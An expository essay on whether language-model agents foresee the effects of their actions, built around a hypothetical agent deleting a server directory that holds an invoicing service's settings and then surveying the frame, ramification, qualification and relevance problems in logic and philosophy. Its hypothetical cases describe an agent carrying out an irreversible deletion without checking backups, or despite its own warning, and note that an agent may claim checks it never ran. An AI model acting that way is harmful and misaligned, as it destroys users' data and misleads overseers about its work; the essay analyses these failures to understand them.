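# Whether language models that choose actions fluently take the consequences into account

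## What it means to consider the consequences of an action

A language model is a neural network that has learned, mostly from written text, to predict how a text continues. Chatbots are the familiar use, but developers also connect these models to software that runs commands, edits files, sends messages and makes payments, and let the model choose each step. Such a system is usually called an agent. Its steps tend to look sensible, since a model that has read many accounts of people repairing servers will usually produce the sort of command people use to repair them. But the command can look sensible even if nothing in the system has worked out what it will do on the particular server at that moment.

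Salman, Halgamuge and Susnjak (2026) warn in *Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems* that a model may propose an action without keeping track of the state of its environment, what the action requires or what follows from it. This claim leaves open how often that happens. Finding out requires first defining "considering the consequences", because the phrase covers several things, and a model may do some of them without the others.

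### How a model's text becomes an action

A model reads and writes tokens, short pieces of text that the software represents as integers. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, runs a model in a cycle. The software assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of the available tools. The model then produces, one token at a time, either a message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as running a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the software runs the command, appends its output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle stops when the model produces a message without requesting another call.

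There is no separate component that decides. As *Agentic Repository Mining* (2026) points out, agents rest on the same token-by-token generation as any other use of a language model. Write $h$ for everything in the prompt so far, and let the tool call $a$ consist of the tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$. The probability that the model issues this call next is then

$$\pi(a \mid h) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid h, x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}).$$

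No term in this product is a prediction of what the call will do. The network may or may not compute such a prediction when it produces its probabilities, and the formula is the same either way.

The harness is the program around the model that supplies its tools, permissions and checks. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that a model never runs anything on its own. It emits a structured request containing a tool's name and some arguments, and other code carries the request out. Li (2026), in *From Prompt to Harness*, adds that a proposed change to a file remains model output until the harness accepts the call and dispatches it. If the call names a tool that does not exist, the harness returns a rejection to the model and the environment stays as it was. So there is always a moment, however short, between the request and the action. The word "agent" more often means the model and the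 harness running together in a loop, though Bolin uses it for the harness itself. The more common sense is the relevant one when asking what the whole system foresaw.

The rest of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the study of systems that learn by acting and receiving rewards. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) defines it formally. The state $s_t$ is the set of facts about the environment at time $t$, whether or not the agent has seen them. The agent sees observations $o_t$, such as the output of a command. Its history $h_t$ contains the observations, actions and any rewards so far. A policy, $\pi(a_t \mid h_t)$, gives the probability of each next action after a given history. In a language agent, the model is the policy. A separate rule for the environment, $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$, gives the probability of each next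 state given the current state and the agent's action.

Anything that predicts the outcome of that second rule is a world model. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) traces the idea to Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that a mind holds a working model of the world and can run it to predict what will happen before acting. The paper is mainly about robots and physical systems, but the idea also applies to a terminal, where the thing to predict is text. A world model can be inside the network or outside it, as a simulator is. One network can also both choose actions and predict their results. *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026) describes agents that learn to predict the next action from the history, and the next observation from the history plus an action. Predicting which command comes next and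 predicting what the terminal will print after it are different tasks, and skill at one does not guarantee skill at the other.

### An agent about to delete a directory

Suppose a company's server has almost run out of disk space and an administrator asks an agent to free some. The agent lists the largest directories and finds `/srv/reports-old`, which takes up 40 gigabytes and hasn't changed in the past 14 months. It prepares a command to delete the directory. Besides old reports, the directory contains `billing.conf`, which holds the settings for the company's invoicing service. The service is running, and it reads that file whenever it starts.

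Listing the directories was a read-only call, one that returns information and changes nothing. The deletion is a state-changing call. *Revisable by Design* (2026) similarly separates what an agent has learned from what it has altered in the world; reading a file adds to what the agent has learned without altering the world. Tool developers can label their tools accordingly. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026), a standard for connecting models to tools, give nearly the same example, in which a user asks an agent to clean up old files and the agent chooses a deletion tool. The label leads the user's software to show what will be deleted and ask for confirmation. But these labels are only hints, and a dishonest server can mark a tool as read-only and delete the files anyway. The labels would also be of little help on the company's server, because the agent lists directories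 and deletes files through the same general-purpose tool, which runs whatever command it receives.

The deletion directly removes the files and frees 40 gigabytes. Nearly everything else stays the same, including the other directories, the user accounts, the customer database and the invoicing program. A reasoner needs this information in some form, though nobody would write out the whole list, and logicians call the difficulty of supplying it the frame problem.

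The invoicing service also loses its settings. This is an indirect effect, a change that follows from the action through some dependency and is not part of the action's description. Thielscher (1997), in *Ramification and Causality*, gives an example of how far such effects can reach. Someone flips a switch and a light goes out; a person in the dark room walks into a chair, which falls into a television set, which implodes and sets off the fire alarm. Thielscher also distinguishes delayed effects and suggests, as a rough guide, that a single step should cover whatever happens until somebody has the chance to intervene. By that standard the invoicing failure is a delayed effect, because the service read its settings into memory when it started and will keep working until its next restart, perhaps weeks away. A quick check for files in current use would miss the settings file, because the service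 closed it after reading it.

A precondition is a fact that must hold for an action to be possible or to work as intended. The directory must exist, and the agent's account needs permission to delete it. On Linux, deleting a file frees its space only once no running program has it open. The most important preconditions in this case are that the agent is on the right machine, not another with the same layout, and that a usable backup exists. The command will succeed without either, but the administrator's goal, a server with free space and nothing of value missing, depends on both. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) uses "precondition" in this wide sense and includes authority. The instruction to "free some space" may not have authorized the agent to delete this directory.

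An action is irreversible if nobody can restore the earlier state with the means at hand. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, give three requirements for exact restoration: there is a full record of the earlier state, whoever acted can already write it back without another person's help, and no outsider has seen the changed state or acted on it. A backup that the agent can read and write back meets the first two. The third fails once the service has gone down and a customer has missed an invoice, because restoring the file does not deliver that invoice on time. Restoration can also cause damage. When Waghmare and Sufi restored a saved copy of a whole file, they lost any edits that somebody had made in the meantime.

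The text of a command doesn't show whether its effects can be undone. The same command may be harmless on a server with good backups and ruinous on one without them. Even people who try to classify tools by how far their effects can be undone find it difficult. Waghmare and Sufi drafted labels for 536 tools with AI assistance, and Sufi then reviewed a sample, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed. The review matched the draft for 75 of 148 tools and rated 67 as harder to undo than the draft had. The review was not an independent test, but some of the differences came from assumptions about who might see a change and who could repair it, which can't be determined from a tool's description.

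### Four questions in place of one

With the example in hand, "did the agent consider the consequences?" splits into four questions:

1. Does the model have the information from which the consequence follows?
2. Does it work out the effects in this particular case?
3. Does it check the facts on which those effects depend?
4. Does the answer change what it does?

Each can get a "no" while the other three get a "yes".

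Suppose the invoicing service runs on a second machine and reaches the directory over the network. The agent has no access to that machine, and nothing in its history mentions it. The agent may reason correctly from the information it has, confirm that no service on its own machine depends on the directory, and be prepared to stop if one did. It still breaks the invoicing because it doesn't know about the second machine.

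An agent can have all the relevant facts in its context and still miss a consequence. For example, an agent about to delete a directory has confirmed the machine's name and tested the backup. Twenty calls ago, a list of running programs showed that the invoicing service takes its settings from `/srv/reports-old/billing.conf`, which is in that directory. The agent would leave the file alone if it realised that the deletion would remove the service's settings, but it never connects the earlier output with the directory.

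An agent can also reason correctly from assumptions it never checks. For example, it notices the settings file and concludes that deleting the directory is acceptable if this is the test server and last night's backup ran. It could check both with one or two read-only calls, but it deletes the directory without making any. The backup job has been failing since March, and the agent would have stopped if it had checked.

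The agent may also do all of this properly and still delete the directory. Its history contains the path of the settings file, and it has written that the invoicing service will fail at the next restart and confirmed that there is no backup. It then outputs the deletion command. Nothing in the loop prevents this, because the warning and the command are successive pieces of output, and the harness runs any valid call unless someone has given it a rule against that call.

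These cases are invented but plausible. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian cite an analysis of three high-profile failures of deployed agents, each of which happened because the agent went ahead when a precondition had not been met.

A good outcome proves none of the four. Suppose a colleague moved `billing.conf` last week and pointed the service at the new location. Deleting the directory then does no harm, and an agent that checked only the directory's size ends up with the same server as one that checked everything. Tests of agents often fail to detect this difference. In the database tasks of AgentBench, as Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian point out, the scoring program compares a fingerprint of the final table with that of the correct table. An agent that correctly guessed a missing record number therefore scores the same as one that looked it up. Telling them apart requires a record of what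 each agent did, and ideally a second run with one fact changed. In the deletion example, one could put the settings file back and see whether the agent still deletes the directory.

Bad outcomes are ambiguous evidence too, since an agent can consider the consequences carefully and still be unlucky. An agent can also act safely without foresight. One that always copies a directory to another disk before deleting it would have left the settings file recoverable in all four cases, without working out what deleting this particular directory would do. That is an excellent habit, and quite possibly better protection than an agent's judgement.

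### Why a fluent explanation is weak evidence

An agent asked why it deleted a directory will probably give a good answer, such as that the reports were old, nothing appeared to be using them, and there were backups. This answer isn't reliable evidence of how the choice was made, because the explanation is generated by the same process as the command. That process favors sentences that fit the prompt and resemble what people write in similar contexts, and people who delete directories often write that they checked the backups first. The model can produce "I confirmed that a backup exists" just as easily when no such check took place. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* similarly distinguishes between an agent's statement that it has booked a flight and the outcome, which is whether a reservation exists in the database.

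Timing matters as well. An explanation that the model writes after the call cannot have influenced the call. Reasoning that comes before it can, and reasoning models, which have had training in writing out long intermediate steps before they answer or act, produce a lot of it. If $z$ stands for that reasoning, the probability of the action becomes

$$\pi(a \mid h) = \sum_{z} p(z \mid h)\, p(a \mid h, z).$$

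Whether the reasoning influences the action then depends on the last factor. It does if, for example, a sentence in $z$ about the invoicing service makes the deletion much less likely. But if the deletion is about equally likely whatever $z$ contains, even good reasoning has little effect. Testing this requires varying $z$, or the facts behind it, and observing the action, since reading a single $z$ can't show its influence.

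An explanation deserves more weight when it is specific to the case. "Deleting files can affect services that depend on them" is true of almost any directory, so a model can write it without having connected this file with this service. If the model instead names `billing.conf` and cites the earlier output that shows which service reads it, the explanation would be false of most directories, and anyone can check it against the record. Such an explanation is decent evidence that the model had the information and connected the file with the service, but not that the backup exists or that the agent would have held back without one.

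An agent that doesn't mention the consequences of an action may still have considered them, because a network can compute a great deal that it never writes down. Suppose an agent looks up which settings files the running services use and then, without comment, picks a different directory to delete. Those actions are better evidence that it took the invoicing service into account than any paragraph about the importance of backups.

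## The frame problem in logic

An administrator knows without thinking that deleting `/srv/reports-old` leaves the customer database alone. A program that reasons in formal logic can't derive this unless someone supplies premises that imply it. McCarthy and Hayes (1969) encountered this difficulty in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, while working out how a program could choose its actions by proving that they achieve a goal. They named it the frame problem, and logicians worked on it for decades. A language model contains no such premises, but the logicians' work shows what information is needed to derive the consequences of an action.

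### Situations, facts and effects

McCarthy and Hayes defined a situation as the complete state of the universe at an instant. Nobody can describe the whole universe, so a program has only some of the facts about a situation. A fluent is anything whose value depends on the situation, such as whether it is raining in a certain place or whether a certain file exists. $\mathit{Exists}(f, s)$ means that file $f$ exists in situation $s$, and $do(a, s)$ is the situation that results from doing action $a$ in $s$.

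An effect axiom describes what an action changes. For deleting a directory $d$, it could be

$$\mathit{In}(f, d) \rightarrow \neg \mathit{Exists}(f, do(\mathit{delete}(d), s)),$$

where $\mathit{In}(f, d)$ means that the path of $f$ lies inside $d$. In words, any file inside the directory is gone after the deletion. Given that `billing.conf` lies inside `/srv/reports-old`, a program can prove that the deletion removes it.

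It can't prove that the customer database survives, even if its premises state that the database existed beforehand and sits in another directory. A conclusion follows from premises only if it holds in every case that fits them, and one case that fits these is that deleting the old reports also wipes the customer database. That case is absurd, but the effect axiom doesn't rule it out, because the axiom covers only files inside the directory.

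McCarthy and Hayes encountered the frame problem in an example about a telephone call. They wanted to prove that a person who looks up someone's number and dials it will get into conversation with them. They assumed, among other things, that the caller had a telephone and that the other person was at home. The proof failed because nothing guaranteed that either fact was still true after the caller looked up the number. They repaired it by adding a premise that looking up a number changes neither fact, which they admitted was ad hoc.

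Such an addition is a frame axiom, a statement that a given action leaves a given fact as it was. The one that protects the customer database is

$$\mathit{Exists}(f, s) \wedge \neg \mathit{In}(f, d) \rightarrow \mathit{Exists}(f, do(\mathit{delete}(d), s)).$$

The only problem with this axiom is that a program needs so many like it. A small system with 10 kinds of action and 50 kinds of fact has 500 pairs of an action and a fact. If each action changes two facts, 480 of those pairs involve no change. McCarthy and Hayes put the number of frame axioms at up to one for each of the 500 pairs. Brachman and Levesque (2005), in their lecture slides *Actions*, double the estimate to about 1,000, because each pair needs one axiom for a true fact staying true and another for a false fact staying false. An eleventh action would then need up to 100 more axioms, although it changes only two facts. With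 100 actions and 1,000 facts, the total is around 200,000. Somebody has to think of all of these, and the program has to reason with them.

### Assuming that things stay as they are

The obvious remedy is to assume that an action changes only what its description mentions. McCarthy and Hayes suggested something like this, and STRIPS, a planning language from 1971, works this way. *Compiling Causal Theories to Successor State Axioms and STRIPS-Like Systems* (Lin, 2003) explains that a STRIPS action has a precondition, a list of facts it makes true and a list of facts it makes false. The planner keeps a list of current facts, updates those that the action makes true or false, and leaves the rest unchanged.

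Assuming that things persist works as a programming technique, but logicians wanted to state the assumption as a premise, so that a program could combine it with the rest of its information. Classical logic can't accommodate this assumption, because it has an open-ended set of exceptions and each new one has to remove a conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* explains that adding premises to a classical theory never removes a conclusion. For example, moving an object doesn't change its color unless someone moves it into a pot of paint, but a classical theory that concludes the color stayed the same can't withdraw that conclusion when the paint is added as a premise.

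So researchers built logics in which a new premise can cancel an old conclusion. Raymond Reiter proposed one in 1980, with a rule for persistence. If a fact holds before an action, and assuming that it still holds afterwards contradicts nothing, conclude that it does. Lifschitz, in *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default*, recounts that Reiter did not try the rule on any particular problem and that it stayed untested for years. McCarthy's own proposal came a little later and got a test almost at once. It uses a predicate $\mathit{Ab}$, for "abnormal":

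$$\mathit{Holds}(q, s) \wedge \neg \mathit{Ab}(q, a, s) \rightarrow \mathit{Holds}(q, do(a, s)).$$

A fact $q$ thus survives action $a$ unless doing $a$ in situation $s$ is abnormal with respect to $q$. McCarthy then had the program assume as little abnormality as possible. More exactly, the program may conclude whatever is true in every minimal model. A model is a way the world might be that fits all the axioms, and it is minimal if no other model's abnormalities are a proper subset of its own.

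### The Yale shooting problem

Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, tried this on a story with three events, and it gave the wrong answer. Somebody loads a gun, waits for a while, and shoots a person who is alive at the start. There are four axioms:

1. The person is alive in the first situation.
2. After a loading, the gun is loaded.
3. If the gun is loaded, a shot leaves the person dead, and the shot is abnormal with respect to the person's staying alive.
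4. Facts persist through events unless something is abnormal, as in McCarthy's formula.

No axiom links waiting to a change in the gun. If we reason forwards in time, the gun is loaded after the loading step and still loaded after the wait, so the shot kills the person. This requires one abnormality, which is that the person stops being alive.

But in another minimal model, the shot is not abnormal, so the person survives it. By the third axiom, the gun can't have been loaded at the time of the shot. It was loaded before the wait, so it must have become unloaded during the wait, which is itself an abnormality.

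| | After loading | After waiting | After shooting | The one abnormality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended model | alive, loaded | alive, loaded | dead, loaded | the shot ends the person's life |
| Unintended model | alive, loaded | alive, not loaded | alive, not loaded | the wait unloads the gun |

Every model has at least one abnormality, because the third axiom applies if the person is alive and the gun is loaded up to the moment of the shot. These two models have exactly one abnormality each, and the abnormalities are different, so both models are minimal. The program can therefore conclude only that the person is dead or alive at the end.

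The invoicing service fits the same pattern. An agent deletes `billing.conf`, a week passes, and the service restarts and fails because its settings are missing. This outcome requires one exception to persistence, since the service stops running. An outcome in which the file comes back by itself during the week and the service restarts normally also requires only one exception, so a program that minimizes change in McCarthy's way can't rule it out.

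Comparing sets of abnormalities ignores the order of events. People reason forwards from what they know, and don't invent an early abnormality to avoid a later one. Yoav Shoham therefore proposed preferring models in which abnormalities happen as late as possible, which gives the right answer for the gun. Hanks and McDermott objected to this as a general rule, pointing out that if several years pass between the wait and the shot, it is reasonable to think that the gun is no longer loaded. They also complained that the conclusions now came entirely from the preference for late abnormalities, and that the logic merely recorded what people had justified on other grounds. They seem to be right, because how long a gun stays loaded depends on facts about guns and the people who handle them, and a general preference among models doesn't contain those facts.

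But the result was narrower than many people thought. Hanks and McDermott showed that Reiter's 1980 logic gives the same two answers, but Lifschitz points out that they used it to minimize $\mathit{Ab}$ and never tried Reiter's own rule for persistence. Researchers later found that this rule corresponds closely to a feature of the programming language Prolog, and by 2001 a program for the Space Shuttle included a version of it.

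### Successor state axioms

Meanwhile Andrew Haas, Lenhart Schubert and Reiter himself took a different approach, which needs no new logic. Instead of preferring worlds with little change, they listed what can cause each change and assumed that the list was complete. Reiter's version, published in 1991, gives each fluent $F$ one successor state axiom. In the form that Brachman and Levesque use, it is

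$$F(x, do(a, s)) \equiv P_F(x, a, s) \vee \bigl(F(x, s) \wedge \neg N_F(x, a, s)\bigr).$$

Here $P_F$ stands for all the conditions under which action $a$ makes $F$ true of $x$, and $N_F$ for all those under which $a$ makes it false. So $F$ is true after an action exactly when the action made it true, or it was already true and the action didn't make it false.

The formula above comes from ordinary effect axioms. $P_F$ combines all the conditions that make $F$ true, and $N_F$ combines all those that make it false. We assume that nothing else changes $F$, so if an action changes $F$ from false to true, $P_F$ must have held, and if it changes $F$ from true to false, $N_F$ must have held. These assumptions are frame axioms because they imply that if $F$ is true and $N_F$ is false, $F$ stays true. If $P_F$ and $N_F$ never hold together and different names stand for different actions, the effect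 axioms and these assumptions combine into the formula.

For the files on the company's server, suppose that only creating a file and deleting a directory affect whether a file exists. The axiom is then

$$\mathit{Exists}(f, do(a, s)) \equiv a = \mathit{create}(f) \vee \bigl(\mathit{Exists}(f, s) \wedge \neg \exists d\,[a = \mathit{delete}(d) \wedge \mathit{In}(f, d)]\bigr).$$

Let $a$ be the deletion of `/srv/reports-old`. This action creates no files, and `billing.conf` is inside the deleted directory, so `billing.conf` no longer exists. The customer database is elsewhere, so it still exists if it did before. Now let $a$ be a restart of the invoicing service. A restart neither creates nor deletes files, so every file that existed still does. Because $a$ stands for any action, we don't need a separate axiom about restarts and files.

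Reiter's approach also avoids the absurd answer in the shooting story. If loading is the only action that affects whether the gun is loaded, then waiting can't unload it, and the person dies. Reiter rules out the unwanted model, so he doesn't need a preference among models.

In the system with 10 actions and 50 facts, about 1,000 frame axioms can be replaced by 50 successor state axioms, one per fact, and 10 precondition axioms, one per action, plus the axioms that keep the action names distinct. According to Brachman and Levesque, the length of each successor state axiom is roughly proportional to the number of actions that affect its fact, which is usually small. Adding an eleventh action that changes two facts means editing two successor state axioms and writing one new precondition axiom.

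The drawback is that an omission makes the axiom false. The axiom for files leaves out moving, so if an agent moves `billing.conf` to another disk, a program using the axiom will prove that the file still exists at its old path. A program that only assumed persistence by default would make the same mistake, but it could withdraw the conclusion when told that the file was gone. Reiter's axiom allows no exceptions, so the correction contradicts it and someone has to rewrite it.

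In *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, Thielscher (1999) separates the representational frame problem, how to write down what stays the same, from the inferential frame problem, how to compute it. Successor state axioms solve the representational problem. But to prove that the customer database exists after twenty actions, a program working directly from the relevant axiom must apply it twenty times, even if none of the actions involved the database. Thielscher's alternative formalism, the fluent calculus, grew mainly out of attempts to avoid this repeated work.

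### Effects that nobody listed under the action

The description of the deletion doesn't include the loss of the invoicing service's settings. Logicians call the difficulty of deriving such indirect effects the ramification problem. To list them all by hand, the successor state axiom for "the service can start" would have to include deleting the directory that holds the settings file, deleting any directory above that one, moving or renaming the file, disconnecting its disk and so on. Lin illustrates why this is hopeless with a large C program, in which it is hard to work out how changing one pointer, a variable that refers to a place in memory, affects all the others. Yet the principle behind the effects is simply that pointers to the same place must have the same value.

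It is more economical to state the dependency once and let a program derive the effects. For the server, the dependency might be

$$\mathit{Uses}(v, f, s) \wedge \mathit{CanStart}(v, s) \rightarrow \mathit{Exists}(f, s),$$

which means that a service $v$ that takes its settings from $f$ can start only if $f$ exists. After the deletion `billing.conf` doesn't exist, so at least one of the conditions on the left must be false. Either the invoicing service can't start, or it no longer takes its settings from that file. People see at once that deleting a file doesn't redirect a service to another one. But the formula is equally true both ways, and each way changes one fact, so counting changes doesn't help any more than it did with the gun.

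What the formula lacks is a direction of causation. Lin's remedy is a separate kind of rule, which on the server would be

$$\mathit{Causes}\bigl(\mathit{Uses}(v, f) \wedge \neg \mathit{Exists}(f),\ \neg \mathit{CanStart}(v)\bigr).$$

A missing settings file now causes the service to be unable to start, and nothing else. Lin wrote a program that compiles the direct effects of each action and rules like this one into successor state axioms. For deleting a directory, the axiom would be that a service can start afterwards if and only if it could start before and none of its settings were in that directory. The program needs a complete list of the objects of each type, here every file and every service, and it relies on the rules' author to avoid contradictions.

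The rule correctly leaves open whether the invoicing service is still running, because the service keeps working until its next restart. A separate axiom about restarts would then predict the failure. The logic can therefore handle the delayed effect without special difficulty, but only because whoever chose the fluents distinguished "running" from "able to start". With a single fluent called "working", the axioms would be wrong about either the week after the deletion or the restart.

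To predict an action's effects, one has to know both the dependencies and how the system enforces them. Debian, a widely used version of Linux, has two tools for removing software, and both follow the rule that an installed program must have the libraries it depends on. If a user tries to remove a library that another program needs, `dpkg` normally refuses, whereas `apt` offers to remove the other program as well. The same rule is therefore a precondition for removing the library in `dpkg`, while in `apt` it gives the removal an indirect effect.

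Engineers used this kind of reasoning in the RCS Advisor, a Space Shuttle program that Lifschitz describes. It checked whether the craft could still maneuver in space after several parts of its control system had malfunctioned. Its writers stated the direct effect of flipping a switch, a change in the switch's position, and the indirect effects followed from rules describing the system. According to Lifschitz, they had good reason to use Reiter's 1980 default, because Haas and Schubert's approach is not straightforward to extend to indirect effects.

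### Preconditions without end

A precondition axiom has the form $\mathit{Poss}(a, s) \equiv \dots$, with the conditions for doing $a$ on the right. A first attempt at the axiom for deleting a directory would require that the directory exists and that the agent's account has permission to delete it. But the deletion also fails if the disk is in read-only mode, if someone has marked a file inside as unchangeable, or if another disk is attached at a folder inside the directory. The qualification problem is that nobody can finish the list, though people delete directories without going through one.

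McCarthy and Hayes also noticed this in their telephone example. The page with the number may be missing from the phone book, the caller may be blind, someone may have inked out the entry, or the company may have misprinted it. "We can think of as many additional difficulties as we wish," they wrote. They suggested a premise that dialing *normally* leads to a conversation. A program could then conclude that dialing will probably lead to one, unless it has a fact that rules this out, such as a breakdown of the phone system. They warned that these ideas were tentative and might prove useless, but the later logics of default reasoning follow much the same plan.

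Such a default is sensible when exceptions are rare or do little harm. But it also lets a program treat a lack of information as confirmation. A program that assumes backups work unless it has a fact to the contrary will conclude that last night's backup exists without looking at the log, just as it would if it had looked and found one. The default doesn't mark the backup as worth checking before an irreversible deletion.

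McCarthy and Hayes separately treated a difficulty that is even closer to an agent's position. Anyone who dials a safe's combination will open it, whether or not they know that the combination is right. But a person can only dial what they *believe* the combination to be. McCarthy and Hayes therefore introduced a term for the person's idea of the combination, and the program can prove that the safe will open only if that idea equals the real combination. Likewise, an agent that means to delete a directory on the test server can only delete it on the machine it takes to be the test server.

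### What the solution presupposes

The *Stanford Encyclopedia* calls the technical frame problem "more-or-less solved", which is fair for the problem as logicians posed it. Reiter's solution covers domains in which every change results from a named action, each action has a definite outcome, and only a few actions affect any given fact. Brachman and Levesque list what it leaves out, including hidden events, simultaneous actions, and continuous change. Later formalisms handle many of these cases, as well as indirect effects, though often under restrictions like Lin's.

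All of this work assumes that someone has already listed the actions, the facts and the causes. With a complete list, the logic gives a concise description and the right conclusions, but it offers no way to obtain the list or to tell that something is missing from it. Philosophers also use the term "frame problem" for the wider problem of how a thinker finds the facts that matter without first examining all the others. The old difficulties remain when a neural network does the reasoning. Wu and Liu (2025), in *ProRAC*, trace many of the errors that language models make about actions to the frame, ramification and qualification problems.

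The Shuttle's engineers could write their list because they had a fixed machine and its designers' documentation. An administrator's server is much harder to describe completely. An agent can run scripts that nobody has described, scheduled jobs create and remove files without any action by the agent, and other people log in and change settings. If the description omits a second machine that runs the invoicing service, even a flawless logical reasoner will prove that the deletion leaves invoicing unharmed.

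## Choosing what is relevant, and whether language models have solved that

Suppose somebody did describe the company's server completely, including the second machine. The description would contain hundreds of thousands of facts, of which perhaps five would be relevant to deleting `/srv/reports-old`. An agent that examined every fact first would never get to act, so it needs some way to pick out the relevant few. This is the relevance problem, the wider of the two problems that philosophers call the frame problem. Language models may seem to have solved it, because they learned from human writing what usually matters.

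### Three robots and a bomb

The philosopher Daniel Dennett introduced the problem with a story in *Cognitive Wheels* (1984). A robot called R1 learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out of the room. The bomb is on the wagon too. R1 has that fact in memory but does not infer that the bomb will come along. An agent makes the same mistake if it has seen the path of `billing.conf` but deletes the directory without inferring that this will delete the file too.

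The designers then build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of a plan before acting on it. It has just proved that pulling out the wagon won't change the color of the walls, and has started on a proof about how often the wheels will turn, when the bomb explodes. Its deductions are valid, but there are endlessly many valid deductions, and nothing in the program puts the one about the bomb ahead of the one about the walls. So the designers build R2D1, which labels implications as relevant or irrelevant and ignores the irrelevant ones. R2D1 has to examine an implication to label it, so it does all of R1D1's work and the labeling as well. It is still outside the room, adding to a list of thousands of implications to ignore, when the bomb goes off.

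Dennett concluded that a planner needs to be a system that "genuinely ignores most of what it knows", and that it can't choose what to ignore by looking at everything first. Better information doesn't solve this problem. He imagines giving R1D1 the correct probability of every effect, such as 0.7864 that the wheels will make an audible noise, 0.999996 that there will be no live elephants in the room, and 0.997 that the bomb will stay on the wagon. Only the last of these effects matters, and R1D1 couldn't work that out from the probabilities.

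Dennett also proposed testing whether someone has taken a fact into account by asking whether they would have acted differently if the fact had been different. He can make himself a midnight snack without much thought, but he would have acted differently if someone had told him that the turkey was poisoned or the plate was dirty. A creature that went through the same motions regardless would be an automaton, even if it made the snack well.

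### Why nobody can draw the boundary in advance

Some mental processes don't have to choose what is relevant, because the information they can use is already fixed. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called these processes encapsulated. *Precis of The Modularity of Mind* (Fodor, 1985) gives the example of a blink. If a friend jabs a finger near your eye, you blink even though you are certain the friend would never hurt you, because the reflex has no access to that belief. Fodor thought that much of perception is encapsulated too, since the two lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion still look unequal to a person who knows they are the same length.

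According to Fodor, thinking has no such limit. He compared it to scientific discovery, in which a fact from one field can settle a question in another. Similarly, the date of an accountant's vacation can matter when deciding whether to delete a directory on the server, if the accountant is the only person who remembers the invoicing settings. Almost any fact can be relevant to almost any decision, given suitable other facts, so no rule based only on the deletion and the files can specify in advance what to consider. But a person has far too many beliefs to search them all for every decision, even one as small as whether to take an umbrella. Fodor called the problem of when to stop thinking "Hamlet's problem", and he considered it a fundamental barrier to explaining thought as computation.

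Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and longtime critic of AI, thought that programmers had created the problem themselves. They stored facts about the world and then needed rules for when each fact matters. But those rules depend on the context, and a program can recognize the context only by picking out its relevant features, which requires a wider context, and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a regress. Dreyfus thought skilled people avoid it because they don't sort through neutral facts. For example, an experienced administrator who sees a `.conf` file among old reports feels at once that it is out of place. *Cognition in Context* (Wheeler, 2008) attributes to Dreyfus the view that the problem comes partly from assuming that representations guide intelligent behavior, and may disappear without that assumption.

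This is a plausible description of expertise, but it doesn't explain how expertise works. Dreyfus appealed to people's "background familiarity with how things in the world behave", but as the *Stanford Encyclopedia* points out, he didn't explain how that familiarity lets people pick out what is relevant in a new situation.

### Competition instead of search

Fodor infers that because anything might be relevant, a thinker would have to search everything. Shanahan and Baars (2005), in *Applying global workspace theory to the frame problem*, dispute that inference. Large searches can take little computation. For example, finding an item in a sorted tree of $n$ items takes about $\log_2 n$ comparisons, or about 30 for a billion items. They also call the design of Dennett's robot absurd, because it works through a long list one item at a time.

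Their alternative is many specialist processes running in parallel, each responding to a different kind of thing. The processes compete for access to a shared workspace, and whatever gets in is broadcast to all the others. When someone looks at an inkblot that resembles an elephant, a process that responds to elephant-like shapes becomes active and wins the competition. A central process doesn't have to check for a face, then a butterfly, then an elephant. In one simple version, each process scores its own relevance and the highest score wins. The central process spends no time on irrelevant information, because no process has to list it.

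I expect any good account of how people choose what is relevant to look something like this, but this one doesn't explain how the specialists come to respond to the right things.

Shanahan grants in his *Stanford Encyclopedia* entry that fast search doesn't solve the problem. A search engine can find every page that mentions bananas and mandolins once somebody types those words, but that doesn't explain how a thinker would come up with them. Shanahan and Baars also set aside cases in which a relevant conclusion follows from stored beliefs that don't themselves look relevant. They argue that how far a thinker can work out the consequences of its beliefs is a separate question from how it selects relevant information. They may be right, but R1 failed because it missed a conclusion, which is the kind of problem they set aside.

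Other replies deny that people do what Fodor wanted explained. Sperber and Wilson (1996) argue in *Fodor's Frame Problem and Relevance Theory* that people use some of the relevant evidence but never all of it. In their example, someone planning dinner for Granny remembers that she likes Italian food and chooses osso bucco, a veal dish, forgetting that she once complained about the quality of veal. Attention and memory favor information that is easy to reach, and experience and evolution have made such information useful more often than chance would. Several lines of thought compete at any time, and a person stops pursuing one when it no longer produces results and others displace it. Peter Carruthers adds in *On Fodor's Problem* that the comparison with science sets the standard too high, because science is a public activity that keeps written records and can take years, while a person thinks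 alone and in seconds.

Fodor answered that pointing to human limits doesn't explain how people draw the line in the right place. The stakes also matter. A rule of stopping early is sensible when forgetting a remark about veal would only lead to one mediocre dinner, but much less sensible before an irreversible deletion.

### What learning from text changes

A language model has no database of sentences for a central program to go through. Training adjusts billions of numerical weights, and the computation needed for the next token depends on the size of the network and the length of the prompt, however many facts the weights encode. The model doesn't have to consider the color of the walls to leave it out. R1D1 and R2D1 ran out of time because they examined facts one by one. A language model doesn't fail in that way, although a reasoning model can still write for too long before it acts.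 The design of a language model is closer to parallel competition than to Dennett's robots. Dreyfus's skilled person is also a fair comparison, since training also replaces explicit rules with responses learned from many examples.

Those examples cover a very wide range. A current model will probably mention backups and programs that depend on the files if asked what could go wrong when someone deletes an old directory, and nobody had to write a rule for this. The case for language models is strong on the computational half of the problem, which is how to avoid going through irrelevant facts.

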